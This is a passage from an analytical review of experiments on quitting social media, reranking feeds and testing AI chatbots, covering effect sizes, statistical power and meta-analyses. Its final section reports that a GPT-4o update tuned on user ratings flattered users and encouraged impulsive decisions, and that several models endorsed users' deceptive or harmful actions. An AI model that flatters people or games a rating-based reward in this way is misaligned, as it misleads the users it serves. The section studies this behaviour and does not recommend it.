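Small studies are also likely to exaggerate the effects they find. With 70 people per group and no adjustment for earlier scores, an estimate must reach 1.96 × √(2/70) ≈ 0.33 SD to be significant, which is more than five times the Facebook effect. If the true effect were 0.06 SD, such a study would get a significant result only about 6% of the time, and about one in six of those results would point in the wrong direction.

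Allcott and colleagues found seven earlier experiments in which people left social media for at least a week. The estimates range from 0.02 SD, in a study of 151 people, to 0.47 SD, in a study of 140. Their average, weighted by precision, is 0.11 SD, nearly twice the Facebook effect. Some of the earlier studies tested a different treatment, such as leaving every platform at once. But if journals prefer significant results, small studies will be published mainly when chance has inflated their estimates. Companies can also leave results unpublished, as Meta did with a deactivation study of its own.

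Poor adherence dilutes the effect, just as phone use does in a browser-extension study, so the experiment needs far more people. If one person in ten complies and the rest are unaffected, a true effect of 0.06 SD shows up as 0.006 SD, and detecting it would take about 436,000 people per group. With the Facebook experiment's 87% compliance, it would take about 5,700, compared with 4,400 if everyone complied. Spending money on compliance can therefore be much better value than spending it on recruitment.

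Blocking software is one way to raise compliance. In *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention*, Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues (2025) asked people to install an app that blocked all internet access on their phones for two weeks. The trial followed 467 people for a month, and the app recorded whether the block was on (Hersko, *Two-week smartphone internet block unlocks health benefits, study finds*). Average screen time fell from 314 minutes a day to 161, then rose to 265 after the block ended. But only 57% of participants installed the app and a quarter stayed offline for the full two weeks, according to the McCombs School of Business' *To Be Happier, Take a Vacation … From Your Smartphone*.

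Castelo and colleagues found better attention, mental health and well-being. They put the effect on depressive symptoms at 0.56, larger than the average effect of antidepressants. But this figure is a dz, which divides the average change by the spread of *changes* within people, whereas an ordinary effect size d uses the spread of *scores* between people. The two are related by

d = dz × √(2(1 − r)),

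where r is the correlation between a person's scores before and after, if the scores vary equally at both times. If r is 0.7, a dz of 0.56 is a d of about 0.43. That would still be seven times the Facebook effect.

Blocking the phone's internet removed email, news and the web browser as well as feeds, so the gain could have come from losing any of them. Participants also knew what they had given up. In an experiment by Walsh and colleagues with 338 participants from Generation Z, one group restricted all digital media on their phones and another restricted only social media. The social media group reported few benefits and some drawbacks. Perhaps the phone as a whole matters more than the feeds on it, but the experiment lasted only eight days, and 338 people split into four groups are enough to detect only large effects.

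### What happens when researchers pool the studies

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies, which should help when each study is too small on its own. Lemahieu, Vander Zwalmen and colleagues (2025), in *The effects of social media abstinence on affective well-being and life satisfaction*, pooled ten studies with 4,674 adults who completely gave up one or more platforms for one to 28 days. The average effect was 0.03 SD on positive emotion (95% confidence interval −0.11 to 0.16), −0.01 SD on negative emotion (−0.13 to 0.10) and 0.03 SD on life satisfaction (−0.17 to 0.22). None of these effects is statistically significant, but every interval includes a benefit as large as the one in the Facebook experiment.

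The intervals are wide despite the thousands of participants because the studies' results differ by more than chance would explain, and the method allows for this by letting the true effect vary from study to study. It weights each study by 1/(τ² + v), where v is the study's own sampling variance and τ² is the variance of true effects between studies. For life satisfaction, τ² was 0.05. A study of 80 people has a v of about 0.05, so its weight is about 10. The 2018 Facebook experiment had 2,813 people, 35 times as many, and a v of roughly 0.001, but its weight is almost 20, only about twice as large.

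That is sensible if the studies are equally good tests of slightly different treatments, but less so if the small ones are worse. The choice of studies also matters. Three of the ten compared the same people at different times rather than two groups. When Lemahieu and colleagues left these out, the effect on positive emotion rose to 0.13 SD, just significant at p = 0.047. Meta-analyses that also include studies of reduced use have produced different results. Lemahieu's team cites one by Ferguson that found no significant effect on mental health. *Social media reduction or abstinence interventions* (2025) found an improvement of 0.156 SD, but only for interventions that lasted at least a week. *The effects of social media restriction* (Burnell, Meter and colleagues, 2025) pooled 32 studies and found a modest average benefit.

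The reviews also disagree about how long a break should last. *Social media reduction or abstinence interventions* recommends at least a week and perhaps three, because studies of that length had better results, while Lemahieu's team found no relation between length and benefit. Studies of different lengths also differ in many other ways, so neither finding is strong evidence. One experiment randomly assigned people to breaks of one to four weeks. It found no effect on well-being at any length, according to *Restricting social networking site use for one week produces varied effects*, but it had only 130 participants.

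Adherence varied widely among the pooled studies, and the share of participants who fully complied can be a misleading measure of it. In one British study, only 13.7% of participants avoided social media for the whole week, but participants cut their use by 83.4% on average, so nearly everyone received most of the treatment. The Carleton participants had a similar failure rate but received hardly any of the treatment.

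### Telling "no meaningful effect" from "cannot tell"

A study may find no significant effect because the effect is too small to matter or because the study has too little data to detect it. Researchers can use an *equivalence test* to distinguish these cases. They choose a margin Δ, the smallest effect they would care about, and run two one-sided tests, one to rule out effects of −Δ or lower and one to rule out effects of +Δ or higher. If both succeed at the 5% level, they conclude that the effect is too small to matter. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies between −Δ and +Δ.

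Applied to the results above, with approximate intervals worked out from the published figures, the test gives these answers:

| Effect of leaving | 90% interval (SD) | Δ = 0.05 | Δ = 0.10 | Δ = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, on mood | 0.03 to 0.09 | cannot tell | too small to matter | too small to matter |
| Instagram, on mood | 0.01 to 0.07 | cannot tell | too small to matter | too small to matter |
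| Ten pooled studies, on positive emotion | −0.09 to 0.14 | cannot tell | cannot tell | too small to matter |
| Ten pooled studies, on life satisfaction | −0.13 to 0.18 | cannot tell | cannot tell | too small to matter |

The Facebook effect is clearly above zero, but too small to matter if the margin is 0.10 SD. That margin is a judgement about importance. Someone deciding whether to quit might reasonably ignore an effect under 0.10 SD, while a regulator responsible for a hundred million users might not. Researchers should therefore choose the margin before they see the data and say whose decision it is meant for.

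Showing that an effect is negligible takes slightly more people than detecting it. If the true effect is zero, an 80% chance of passing the test requires about 17.1/Δ² people per group, or 4,800 for a margin of 0.06 SD. The test also covers only the average effect. In the pooled studies, true effects on life satisfaction varied between studies with an SD of about 0.22 (the square root of τ²), so some breaks could have helped noticeably and others done harm even if the average was near zero.

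Equivalence tests do not solve the problem of poor adherence. If telling people to cut down has an effect between −0.15 and 0.15 SD, and one person in ten obeys, the effect of actually cutting down lies between −1.5 and 1.5 SD, a range that excludes almost nothing. A larger sample could show that the instruction is useless, but cutting down might still help a great deal.

*Testing the Casual Impact of Social Media Reduction Around the Globe* (Rathje, Ašimović and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test now under way. The team plans to enrol more than 8,000 people in 23 countries in an experiment on using social media less for two weeks. The outcomes are well-being, news knowledge, exposure to online hostility and attitudes to other groups. The study is a registered report, which means that *Nature* accepted the plan before the main data collection, so publication does not depend on how striking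 the results are. The team is collecting data throughout 2026 and has not yet published results.

With two equal groups of 4,000, the experiment could detect an average effect as small as about 0.06 SD, or somewhat smaller after adjusting for people's earlier scores. A single country would supply about 350 people, enough to detect only effects of about 0.30 SD or larger. The team can therefore learn more by comparing broad types of country, such as rich and poor ones, than by ranking individual countries. These figures assume that participants actually cut down.

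### Leaving alone and leaving together

These experiments removed scattered individuals while most of their friends stayed. Let Y(a, b) be a person's well-being, where a is 1 if that person uses the platform and 0 if not, and b is 1 or 0 for everyone else. A deactivation experiment measures

Y(0, 1) − Y(1, 1).

An experiment in which one person quits while everyone else stays measures Y(0, 1) − Y(1, 1), but a government considering a ban needs to know Y(0, 0) − Y(1, 1). These differ by Y(0, 0) − Y(0, 1), the amount a non-user gains when everyone else leaves too. That amount would be positive if the worst part of quitting is missing what friends are doing online. It could be negative if non-users benefit from friends who pass on news and invitations.

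In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) asked US college students how much they would need to be paid to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while other students stayed on. They also asked how much the students would pay, or need to be paid, if the others deactivated too. On average, TikTok users wanted $59 to leave alone but would have paid $28 for everyone to leave, including themselves. For Instagram, the figures were $47 and $10.

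Compared with the present situation, the average user values being the only one off TikTok at −$59 and having everyone off it at +$28. The $87 difference is the harm to a non-user from others still being on it. A company could cite the $59 as proof that its users value the product, yet most of them might prefer that it did not exist. An experiment that removes one person at a time also captures the harm of being left out, so it could find no benefit from quitting even if everyone would be better off if they all quit together.

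Money is an imperfect measure of well-being, and the students were pricing a situation they had never experienced. In the 2018 experiment by Allcott and colleagues, people asked for less money to give up Facebook once they had tried living without it, so the $59 may also be too high.

A direct test would assign whole schools or friendship groups at random. This takes more participants than assigning individuals would, because people in the same school resemble each other. The number needed grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each school and ρ is the share of the variation in scores that lies between schools. With 500 pupils per school and a ρ of 0.02, the factor is about 11, and detecting an effect of 0.06 SD would take about 48,000 pupils, or 96 schools, in each group. If leaving together had an effect of 0.2 SD, the formula gives about nine schools per group, though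 a few more would be prudent.

*What can we learn from Australia's social media ban for teens?* (Nowak, 2026) describes Australia's ban on social media for under-16s, which removed a whole age group at once, without a randomly chosen control group. Non-random comparisons can be badly wrong, and in the 2020 election data they sometimes gave an effect with the opposite sign to the experiment's. Teenagers are also largely missing from the randomised evidence, since both the election study and Lemahieu's meta-analysis covered only adults. The British government commissioned a study of three kinds of restriction on 13- to 17-year-olds (Savanta, *Social media restriction pilots*), but it was qualitative and so cannot give an effect size.

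### What quitting reveals about tuning

Because a withdrawal experiment removes the whole product and not just its tuning, its result is the sum of two effects that it cannot separate:

Y(no feed) − Y(hard tuning) = [Y(no feed) − Y(mild tuning)] + [Y(mild tuning) − Y(hard tuning)].

The last bracket is the damage done by tuning, and the Facebook result of 0.06 SD does not set an upper limit on it. If a mildly tuned Facebook would improve mood by 0.10 SD compared with no Facebook, hard tuning must have lowered mood by 0.16 SD. If a mildly tuned Facebook would instead lower mood by 0.06 SD, hard tuning did no damage, and changing the ranking back would not help.

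People who left Instagram spent the time on other apps, many of which also rank content to hold attention. If all these apps were equally harmful, the experimenters would find no effect from replacing Instagram with the others.

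## Experiments that change what a feed optimises

A reranking experiment changes only the rule that selects the posts people see. They keep the same app, friends and habits, so the experiment can measure the effect of the feed's tuning by itself, which a withdrawal experiment cannot do.

The result still depends on which rule replaces the usual one. The simplest replacement is a *chronological feed*, which shows the newest posts first, usually only from accounts that a person follows. It ignores predictions of engagement, but it also drops posts from strangers, gives more room to people who post often, and removes any demotion of spam or clickbait. Other experiments keep the platform's ranking as a base and move, remove or add particular kinds of post. None of the experiments below lowers only the weight on engagement and leaves the rest of the ranking unchanged.

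### Chronological feeds during the 2020 election

In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta to move randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds from 24 September to 23 December 2020. These users spent much less time on the two platforms, and Fortune (2023) reports that they spent more on TikTok, YouTube and other sites. They saw more political and more untrustworthy content on both platforms, but less uncivil content on Facebook. Neither their political attitudes nor their polarisation detectably changed. Two companion experiments reduced reshared posts and posts from like-minded sources, and attitudes did not change in those either, according to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*

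The drop in time spent confirms that Meta's ranking raises engagement. It is harder to tell why attitudes didn't change, because the chronological feed altered several things at once. It showed users less incivility, which might reduce hostility between parties, but more untrustworthy political content, which might increase it, and the two effects could cancel out.

In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) also objected that the control group did not have Facebook's normal feed. Around the election, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to its ranking, partly to show people less news from untrustworthy sources. Guess and colleagues had reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. Using a separate dataset of news links, Bagchi and colleagues found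 that the untrustworthy share of news views on Facebook fell by about 24% between 3 November 2020 and 8 March 2021, when the changes could have been in force.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Set the untrustworthy share in the chronological feed at 100, so that the control feed's average is 59.1. The emergency period covered 51 of the experiment's 91 days. If the changes cut the share by 24% on those days, and people's viewing was spread evenly, the normal algorithm's share *s* satisfies

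s × (40 + 51 × 0.76) / 91 = 59.1,

which gives a value of about 68. The normal algorithm would then have shown 32% less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, instead of 41% less. The two sets of figures only roughly fit together, because Bagchi and colleagues rated news outlets, while Guess and colleagues counted posts from sources with at least two reports against them. A surge of false claims after the election may also have hidden part of the changes' effect.

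Guess and colleagues replied that their conclusions stood. In a letter quoted in Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*, they said they had compared the chronological feed with whatever ranking Facebook was running during the study, and that the original paper had warned that a different ranking could give different results. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, told the editor of *Science* that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but the researchers had not discussed them much. Meta said it had been open about the changes.

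The reply is correct about the comparison the experiment made. But many readers wanted to know about Facebook's usual ranking, and the experiment tested an unusually cautious version. Nobody knows whether the usual version would have polarised people more. Platforms do not register changes to their algorithms the way researchers preregister their plans, so a tester needs a dated record of everything that changed in the control feed.

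A newer study has the same problem. UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) points out that it also used data from the emergency period and counted only sources that fact-checkers had already caught. The article cites an estimate that unflagged misleading posts about Covid vaccines had 46 times the total impact of flagged ones. A feed could therefore score well on the study's measure and still show people a lot of misleading content.

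### What Twitter users said they wanted

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared Twitter's (now X's) engagement-based ranking with users' stated preferences. In February 2023, the researchers collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 American users, some of whom took part more than once. One set was the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown, and the other was the ten latest from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like them.

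| Engagement ranking compared with chronological | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Author expresses anger | +0.47 SD | +0.75 SD |
| Reader feels angry | +0.27 SD | +0.37 SD |
| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 SD | −0.18 SD |

The algorithm's tweets also made people feel slightly happier (0.12 SD) and worse about their political opponents (0.17 SD). The opposing side's share of political tweets was higher in the algorithmic set (16%) than in the chronological one (11%), so the algorithm did not confine people to their own side's tweets.

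Of these experiments, the one in the last row of the table comes closest to a direct check of the proxy. Twitter's engagement-optimised ranking has a large effect on how long people stay, but they wanted the tweets it selected only slightly more than the newest ones. For political tweets, they wanted the ranking's selection less than the newest ones.

Milli and colleagues then re-sorted each person's roughly twenty tweets by whether the person had wanted to see them, and kept the top ten. This set was certain to score higher on stated preference, because they used the same answers to select it. It was also less angry and less partisan than the engagement set, but most of the improvement came from removing tweets by the other side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while tweets hostile to the other side made up about the same share of political tweets as before. When they broke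 ties in favour of less hostile tweets, they kept the gain in stated preference and avoided most of this problem.

Nobody used the re-sorted feed, so we don't know whether people would spend less time on it or be glad of it a month later. The pool of tweets was also tiny, and Twitter had picked half of it for engagement. A platform choosing from thousands of posts might find polite ones from the other side that people would welcome. People may also be more reflective, in the sense Kleinberg and colleagues model, when rating a tweet in a survey than when scrolling late at night.

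### Switching X's algorithm on and off

By the summer of 2023, X users could choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid US users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people finished. Because 76% had been using the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one, the researchers could study switching the algorithm on separately from switching it off.

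| Outcome | Switching on | Switching off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.14 SD | −0.06 SD (p = 0.08) |
| Conservative views on policy and current events | +0.12 SD | no significant effect |
| Hostility between parties | no significant effect | no significant effect |
| Well-being | no significant effect | no significant effect |

People who switched the algorithm on were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm promoted conservative content, and that people who saw this content began to follow conservative activists and kept following them after switching the algorithm off. Switching it off did not restore their old chronological feed, because the algorithm had changed whom they followed.

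This may help explain why Guess and colleagues found no change in attitudes. Someone who moves to a chronological feed after years of recommendations still sees pages and people that the algorithm suggested. An experiment that switches tuning off therefore measures the effect of stopping it now, which may be much smaller than the effect it has already had.

The asymmetry may also arise because the algorithm has more influence on people who had avoided it. The 24% had turned down X's default feed, so they were probably unusual users. The experiment randomised who switched within each group, but not who belonged to which group.

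The well-being result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the experiment could easily have missed an effect of 0.06 SD, the size of the one from leaving Facebook. The switching-on comparison had about 600 people in each arm and the switching-off comparison about 1,900. Without adjustment for earlier answers, samples of those sizes give an 80% chance of detecting effects of 0.16 SD and 0.09 SD respectively. The change in political views is not obviously a harm or a benefit, but it shows that a selection rule can alter what people think within two months.

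### Moving or hiding hostile posts

Switching to a chronological feed changes so many things at once that it is hard to say which change mattered. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) isolated one suspected cause, posts hostile to the other party or to democratic norms. It used a language model to check the political posts in people's X feeds for eight signs of this hostility, such as support for partisan violence. Posts with at least four signs made up 10.6% of what people saw.

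The 1,256 participants used a browser extension for ten days in the summer of 2024. After three days with no change, it pushed hostile posts down for some people and inserted more of them for others, while two control groups kept their normal feeds. Participants rated the opposing party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100 degrees:

| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
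| Exposure to hostile posts | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth, surveyed after the experiment | +2.1 degrees (0.2 to 4.1) | −2.5 degrees (−4.8 to −0.2) |
| Anger, surveyed in the feed (out of 100) | −5.1 points | +5.1 points |

The brackets give 95% confidence intervals. The effects on warmth are about equal and opposite, although exposure changed four times as much in one group as in the other. Perhaps the first few hostile posts cause most of the harm, or perhaps the inserted posts had a stronger effect because the researchers matched them to each person's politics. The intervals are also wide enough that the similarity could be a coincidence.

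Anger and sadness changed while people were reading, but the groups did not differ significantly when participants looked back on the week afterwards. Piccardi and colleagues think the emotional effects were short-lived, though a question about a whole week may also not be sensitive enough to detect them. Demand effects are unlikely to explain any of these results, since 74% of participants said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X.

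Reranking had no significant effect on time spent, likes or reposts. Hostile political posts attracted no more engagement than moderate political posts, although political posts attracted more than other posts. So X could probably have demoted the hostile ones with little loss of the engagement it optimises for.

Other evidence suggests that removing unpleasant content reduces engagement more. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues used a browser extension to hide toxic posts on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. People spent less time on the platforms and engaged less in other ways. The effects on welfare were mixed. Toxic posts seem to make people curious, so they may click on them without being glad they did, but some people apparently do value having access to them. A platform that ranks for engagement has a reason to keep such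 posts, and the experiment does not establish that users would be better off without them.

### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

The largest reranking experiment run without a platform's help tested five different replacements. Stray and colleagues chose two of the ranking algorithms themselves and found the other three through a competition:

- *Uprank Bridging* moved up posts and comments that software scored as compassionate, curious, respectful or well reasoned.
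- *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* did the same and also moved down insults, threats and moral outrage.
- *Challenging Stereotypes* replaced the most political fifth of posts with ones that defied expectations, such as a liberal voicing doubts about immigration.
- *Diverse Approval* replaced posts on political and social issues with others that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value.
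- *Add News* inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets, matched to each person's interests.

Roughly 1,300 to 1,450 people received each ranker on Facebook, Reddit and X, and about 2,700 kept the platforms' own rankings. The first two rankers started in early September 2024 and the other three in October, so participants assigned to the later three had used them for only about three months by the last survey in January. The researchers planned to average the results over all five rankers and examine ten primary outcomes, two of which they later merged into a single index of experiences on the platforms.

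| Outcome | Average effect |
|---|---|
| Polarisation | **−0.027 SD** |
| Experiences and meaningful connections on the platforms | **−0.038 SD** |
| Well-being | −0.003 SD |
| Empathy with the other party | +0.012 SD |
| Support for violence by one's own party | +0.020 SD |
| Belief that the other party supports violence | +0.018 SD |
| News knowledge | −0.024 SD |
| Negative emotions, surveyed in the feed | no significant effect |
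| Active time on Facebook | **−0.37 minutes a day** |
| Active time on Reddit | **−0.20 minutes a day** |
| Active time on X | **+0.32 minutes a day** |

Bold figures are significant at the 5% level. The polarisation index combines the feeling thermometer with a question about having friends in each party. On the thermometer, the gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other party narrowed by 1.5 degrees from an average of about 40, but this change is not significant at the 5% level on its own. Stray and colleagues compare it with a rise of about 0.6 degrees a year in the United States over recent decades.

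With ten outcomes, a cautious reader might require a p-value below 0.005 for each. The published standard errors imply p-values of about 0.02 for polarisation and 0.002 for experiences on the platforms. The evidence that the new feeds made people's experiences slightly worse is therefore stronger than the evidence that they reduced polarisation, although the team's announcement, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, leads with the reduction in polarisation.

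The rankers *Add News* (−0.068 SD) and *Challenging Stereotypes* (−0.064 SD) account for most of the worse experiences. Both put posts from unfamiliar accounts into people's feeds. The team suggests that news about the other side may be depressing, and admits that it did not try out the rankers on users first. Although *Add News* worsened users' experiences, it also reduced polarisation (−0.044 SD), one of the two significant effects on that outcome. It showed people more news but did not improve their news knowledge, which was its main purpose.

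*Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* reduced polarisation by 0.042 SD without clearly worsening people's experiences, which makes it the most promising of the five rankers. But the experiment was too small to show that any of them was better than another.

### Time spent, well-being and dropout

If X's ranking kept people on the site for as long as possible, any other ranking should have reduced their time there. Stray and colleagues conclude from the increase in time on X that platforms can sometimes help society without losing engagement. That is plausible, but the averages for active time may leave out three of the five rankers, because they are almost identical to the averages that the paper gives separately for the two bridging rankers. A simple average over all five would be −0.29 minutes on Facebook, −0.12 on Reddit and +0.13 on X. One ranker, *Diverse Approval*, reduced time on X by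 half a minute.

Chance may also have contributed. Before the rankers started, the people assigned to them spent about 10% more time on Facebook than the control group and about 14% less on X. Neither gap was statistically significant. But the analysis compares each person's later use with their own earlier use, so if the gaps partly closed by themselves, the rankers would appear to reduce time on Facebook and increase it on X. This would not explain the fall on Reddit.

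The well-being result is unusually precise. Its 90% confidence interval runs from about −0.03 to +0.03 SD, so the effect of the change people received was too small to matter by an equivalence test, even with a margin of 0.05 SD. But the change was also small, because tracked use of the three sites on a computer averaged under nine minutes a day, while about half the participants said they spent more than 90 minutes a day on social media. Reranking everything they saw, including on their phones, could have a larger effect.

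Dropout is the most obvious weakness. The plan allowed for up to 12,000 people in the final survey, and 3,739 answered it. The team thinks many people removed the extension early because they did not understand when they would be paid. It argues in defence that dropout was even, since 53% of the main sample answered at least one of the two later surveys and the rate differed by only 0.3 percentage points between people with new rankers and the control group. The kinds of people who tended to stay were also similar in both groups, judged by traits such as education, party and earlier polarisation. The polarisation result barely changed when the minimum time people had to keep the extension was changed from a week to two days or two weeks.

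These checks make serious bias less likely, but they cover only traits the researchers measured, and groups with equal dropout rates can still lose different kinds of people. Even a fair comparison would be based only on people willing to keep a research extension for months.

### A sleep reminder that increased late-night use

In all these experiments, the platform's software keeps learning from what people do. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes a case in which this learning may have reversed the effect of a change. A Chinese short-video platform with over 400 million daily users asked 28 celebrities to record friendly clips telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. For a week in 2022, the platform ranked these clips higher between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of its users, until each user had been shown one.

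Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. Late-night use was 14.75% *higher* in the group with the reminders, and total use was 2.18% higher. People who never opened the app at night were unaffected, as expected. Late-night use was still 3.6% higher eight weeks later, long after the platform had stopped promoting the clips.

Their explanation is that the clips worked as an accidental experiment on viewers' tastes. A recommender that rarely shows someone celebrity videos has little evidence about whether that person likes them. Viewers' responses to the clips provided some, and the system adjusted its later recommendations. After the campaign, recommendations shifted towards games, anime and sport, and away from books and cars. The shift was largest for the kinds of video that had tended to appear alongside celebrity content in fans' feeds. In nearly every category,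 viewers also became more likely to watch what the system recommended, which suggests that it was matching videos to their tastes better. There was no gain for live streams, which a different part of the app supplied, so a general fondness for the platform is an unlikely cause.

The increase in use is well supported, because it comes from random assignment and a very large sample, but the explanation is less certain. Only 18% of the treatment group and 2% of the control group saw a reminder, so to produce the increase, a single clip of under thirty seconds would have had to nearly double the late-night use of those it reached. Over the following eight weeks, celebrity videos gained only 0.6% in recommendation share while games gained 3.9%, which is odd if the system had mainly learned that people liked celebrities. The ranking also takes the time of day into account. If it offers more games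 and anime to people who stay up later, part of the shift could be a result of the extra late-night use rather than its cause.

In Luo and colleagues' study, a campaign meant to reduce a side-route harm increased the behaviour behind it. If the study had counted only how many people saw a reminder, the campaign would have appeared successful. The study did not measure sleep or well-being.

The case also matters for reranking experiments, because a platform that learns from participants' altered behaviour could strengthen or weaken the treatment. Researchers can check for this by comparing the platform's original lists, which the extension receives before altering them. If those lists diverge between the groups, the recommender has adapted. Researchers cannot easily detect learning that spreads to the control group through a shared model. Luo and colleagues think such spillover would make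 their estimates too low.

### Why the results differ

The studies seem to disagree most about polarisation. Chronological feeds did not change it on Facebook, Instagram or X, while moving hostile posts did. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team attributes this difference to the rankings tested, which is probably a large part of the explanation, since a chronological feed removes some divisive posts and lets in others. Most of these studies also could not distinguish an effect of 0.03 SD from zero, so a finding of "no effect" in one and a tiny effect in another may not conflict.

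The timing of the questions explains some of the remaining differences between studies. Milli and colleagues asked people how they felt about the other party straight after each tweet and found clear effects. In Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, cutting hostile posts raised warmth toward the other party by 3.2 degrees when the question appeared in the feed and by 2.1 degrees when it was asked after the experiment. Reactions to a post seem stronger than lasting changes in attitude, so a tester who measures only one could badly misjudge the other.

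How an algorithm changes what people see depends on the platform and on the feed it is compared with. Meta's algorithm showed less untrustworthy content than a chronological feed, at least in late 2020, whereas X's algorithm in 2023 demoted traditional news media. Facebook's algorithm added more content from people's own political side than from the other side, while Twitter's added more from the other side. All of these feeds used predicted engagement, but their owners combined it with other rules and applied it to different networks. A result from one feed is therefore weak evidence about another, or about the same feed after a change of ownership.

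There is less disagreement about well-being, mainly because there is less evidence. The two experiments that measured it over weeks or months found no effect. This does not contradict the small gain from leaving Facebook, because quitting removes the whole product and frees half an hour a day, while an extension changes a few minutes of use. The experiments so far do not show whether a large change to the ranking of everything a person sees would make them feel better.

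### What tests on individual users miss

In all of these experiments, participants saw posts that other people had written for the old ranking. If a platform changed the ranking for everyone, creators would gradually learn what the new ranking rewarded. Stray and colleagues expect this to increase the benefit of their rankers, because politicians and journalists would gain more from constructive posts than from outrage. They also expect people who become less hostile to share less hostile material with their friends.

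Creators could also learn to score well without being constructive. The team had planned to reward nuance, but dropped that score because it mostly picked out long comments. Such a flaw only adds noise in an experiment on a few thousand scattered users. But if a whole platform used the score, people would discover that padding their comments made them more visible, and the link between the score and real nuance would weaken further.

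Audiences and rankings also influence each other over time. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports controlled experiments in which rewarding engagement and personalising the ranking together made audiences more polarised and increased their consumption of extreme content. An experiment that changes one person's feed while everyone else's clicks still shape the ranking would miss most of this effect.

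A better test would assign whole communities, such as Reddit forums or regions with their own language, to different rankings for long enough that creators adapt. Like assigning whole schools to leave a platform together, this needs many more participants than assigning individuals. It also usually needs the platform's cooperation, though open networks may offer a way around that. Members of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team are building ranking software for Bluesky, where users will be able to choose such feeds for themselves. Researchers would still have to assign some feeds at random, because people who choose a calmer feed will differ from those who do not.

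## Experiments with AI chatbots and tutors

A chatbot writes its answers, whereas a feed selects from existing posts, so tuning a chatbot changes the content directly, and the effect can appear as soon as the developer releases a new version. Experimenters can also instruct one chatbot to behave in two ways and randomly assign people to each. Most of the trials below do this or compare a chatbot with some other activity. None of them tunes the same chatbot harder for user ratings, so they test only behaviour that such tuning may produce.

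### The flattering update to ChatGPT

Developers usually train a chatbot to raise a score that combines several *reward signals*, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The weight on each signal affects how the chatbot behaves.

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. Four days later it began to withdraw the update because the model had become noticeably *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The model also encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

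A few days later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained what the company thought had gone wrong. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and had also changed the model's memory and the freshness of its data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but the company believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

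An invented example shows how harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. An honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on users' ratings, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If w is the weight on ratings, the totals are

honest: 8(1 − w) + 5w = 8 − 3w

flattering: 6(1 − w) + 9w = 6 + 3w.

The flattering answer wins once w exceeds one third. If w starts at 0.2 and two changes each add 0.1, the honest answer still wins after either change alone but loses after both.

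Before OpenAI released the update, its automated evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model in a randomised test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the users' response. In its first statement, quoted in Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

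The randomised test could not have exposed the model's sycophancy, because it measured thumbs-up ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use. OpenAI had just trained the model to earn thumbs-up ratings, so good ratings in the test were not independent evidence that the model was better for users. OpenAI has since said it will test for sycophancy before each release and let testers' doubts block a launch even when the test results are good.

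This is a rare public account of a company's tuning going wrong, but OpenAI wrote it and called it an early assessment. The company made several changes at once, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the flattery came from the ratings. It also did not report measuring whether the flattery left anyone worse off.

### Flattery and willingness to apologise

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues measured how common flattery is and how it affects people. They tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini and models from the Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral families, and counted how often their replies endorsed what a user had done or planned to do.

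The models endorsed the user's action 48% more often than people did across 3,027 requests for advice. They sided with the poster in 51% of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute, although the forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong. They also endorsed 47% of 6,560 statements describing deception, lawbreaking or other potentially harmful acts.

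The paper's headline figure is that models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. This appears to be the average gap across the three results, which would make it 49 percentage points rather than 49 percent. The human rate on the Reddit posts was zero only because the researchers selected posts where the human verdict went against the poster. The figure therefore depends on the mix of messages tested and does not estimate how often flattery occurs in ordinary use.

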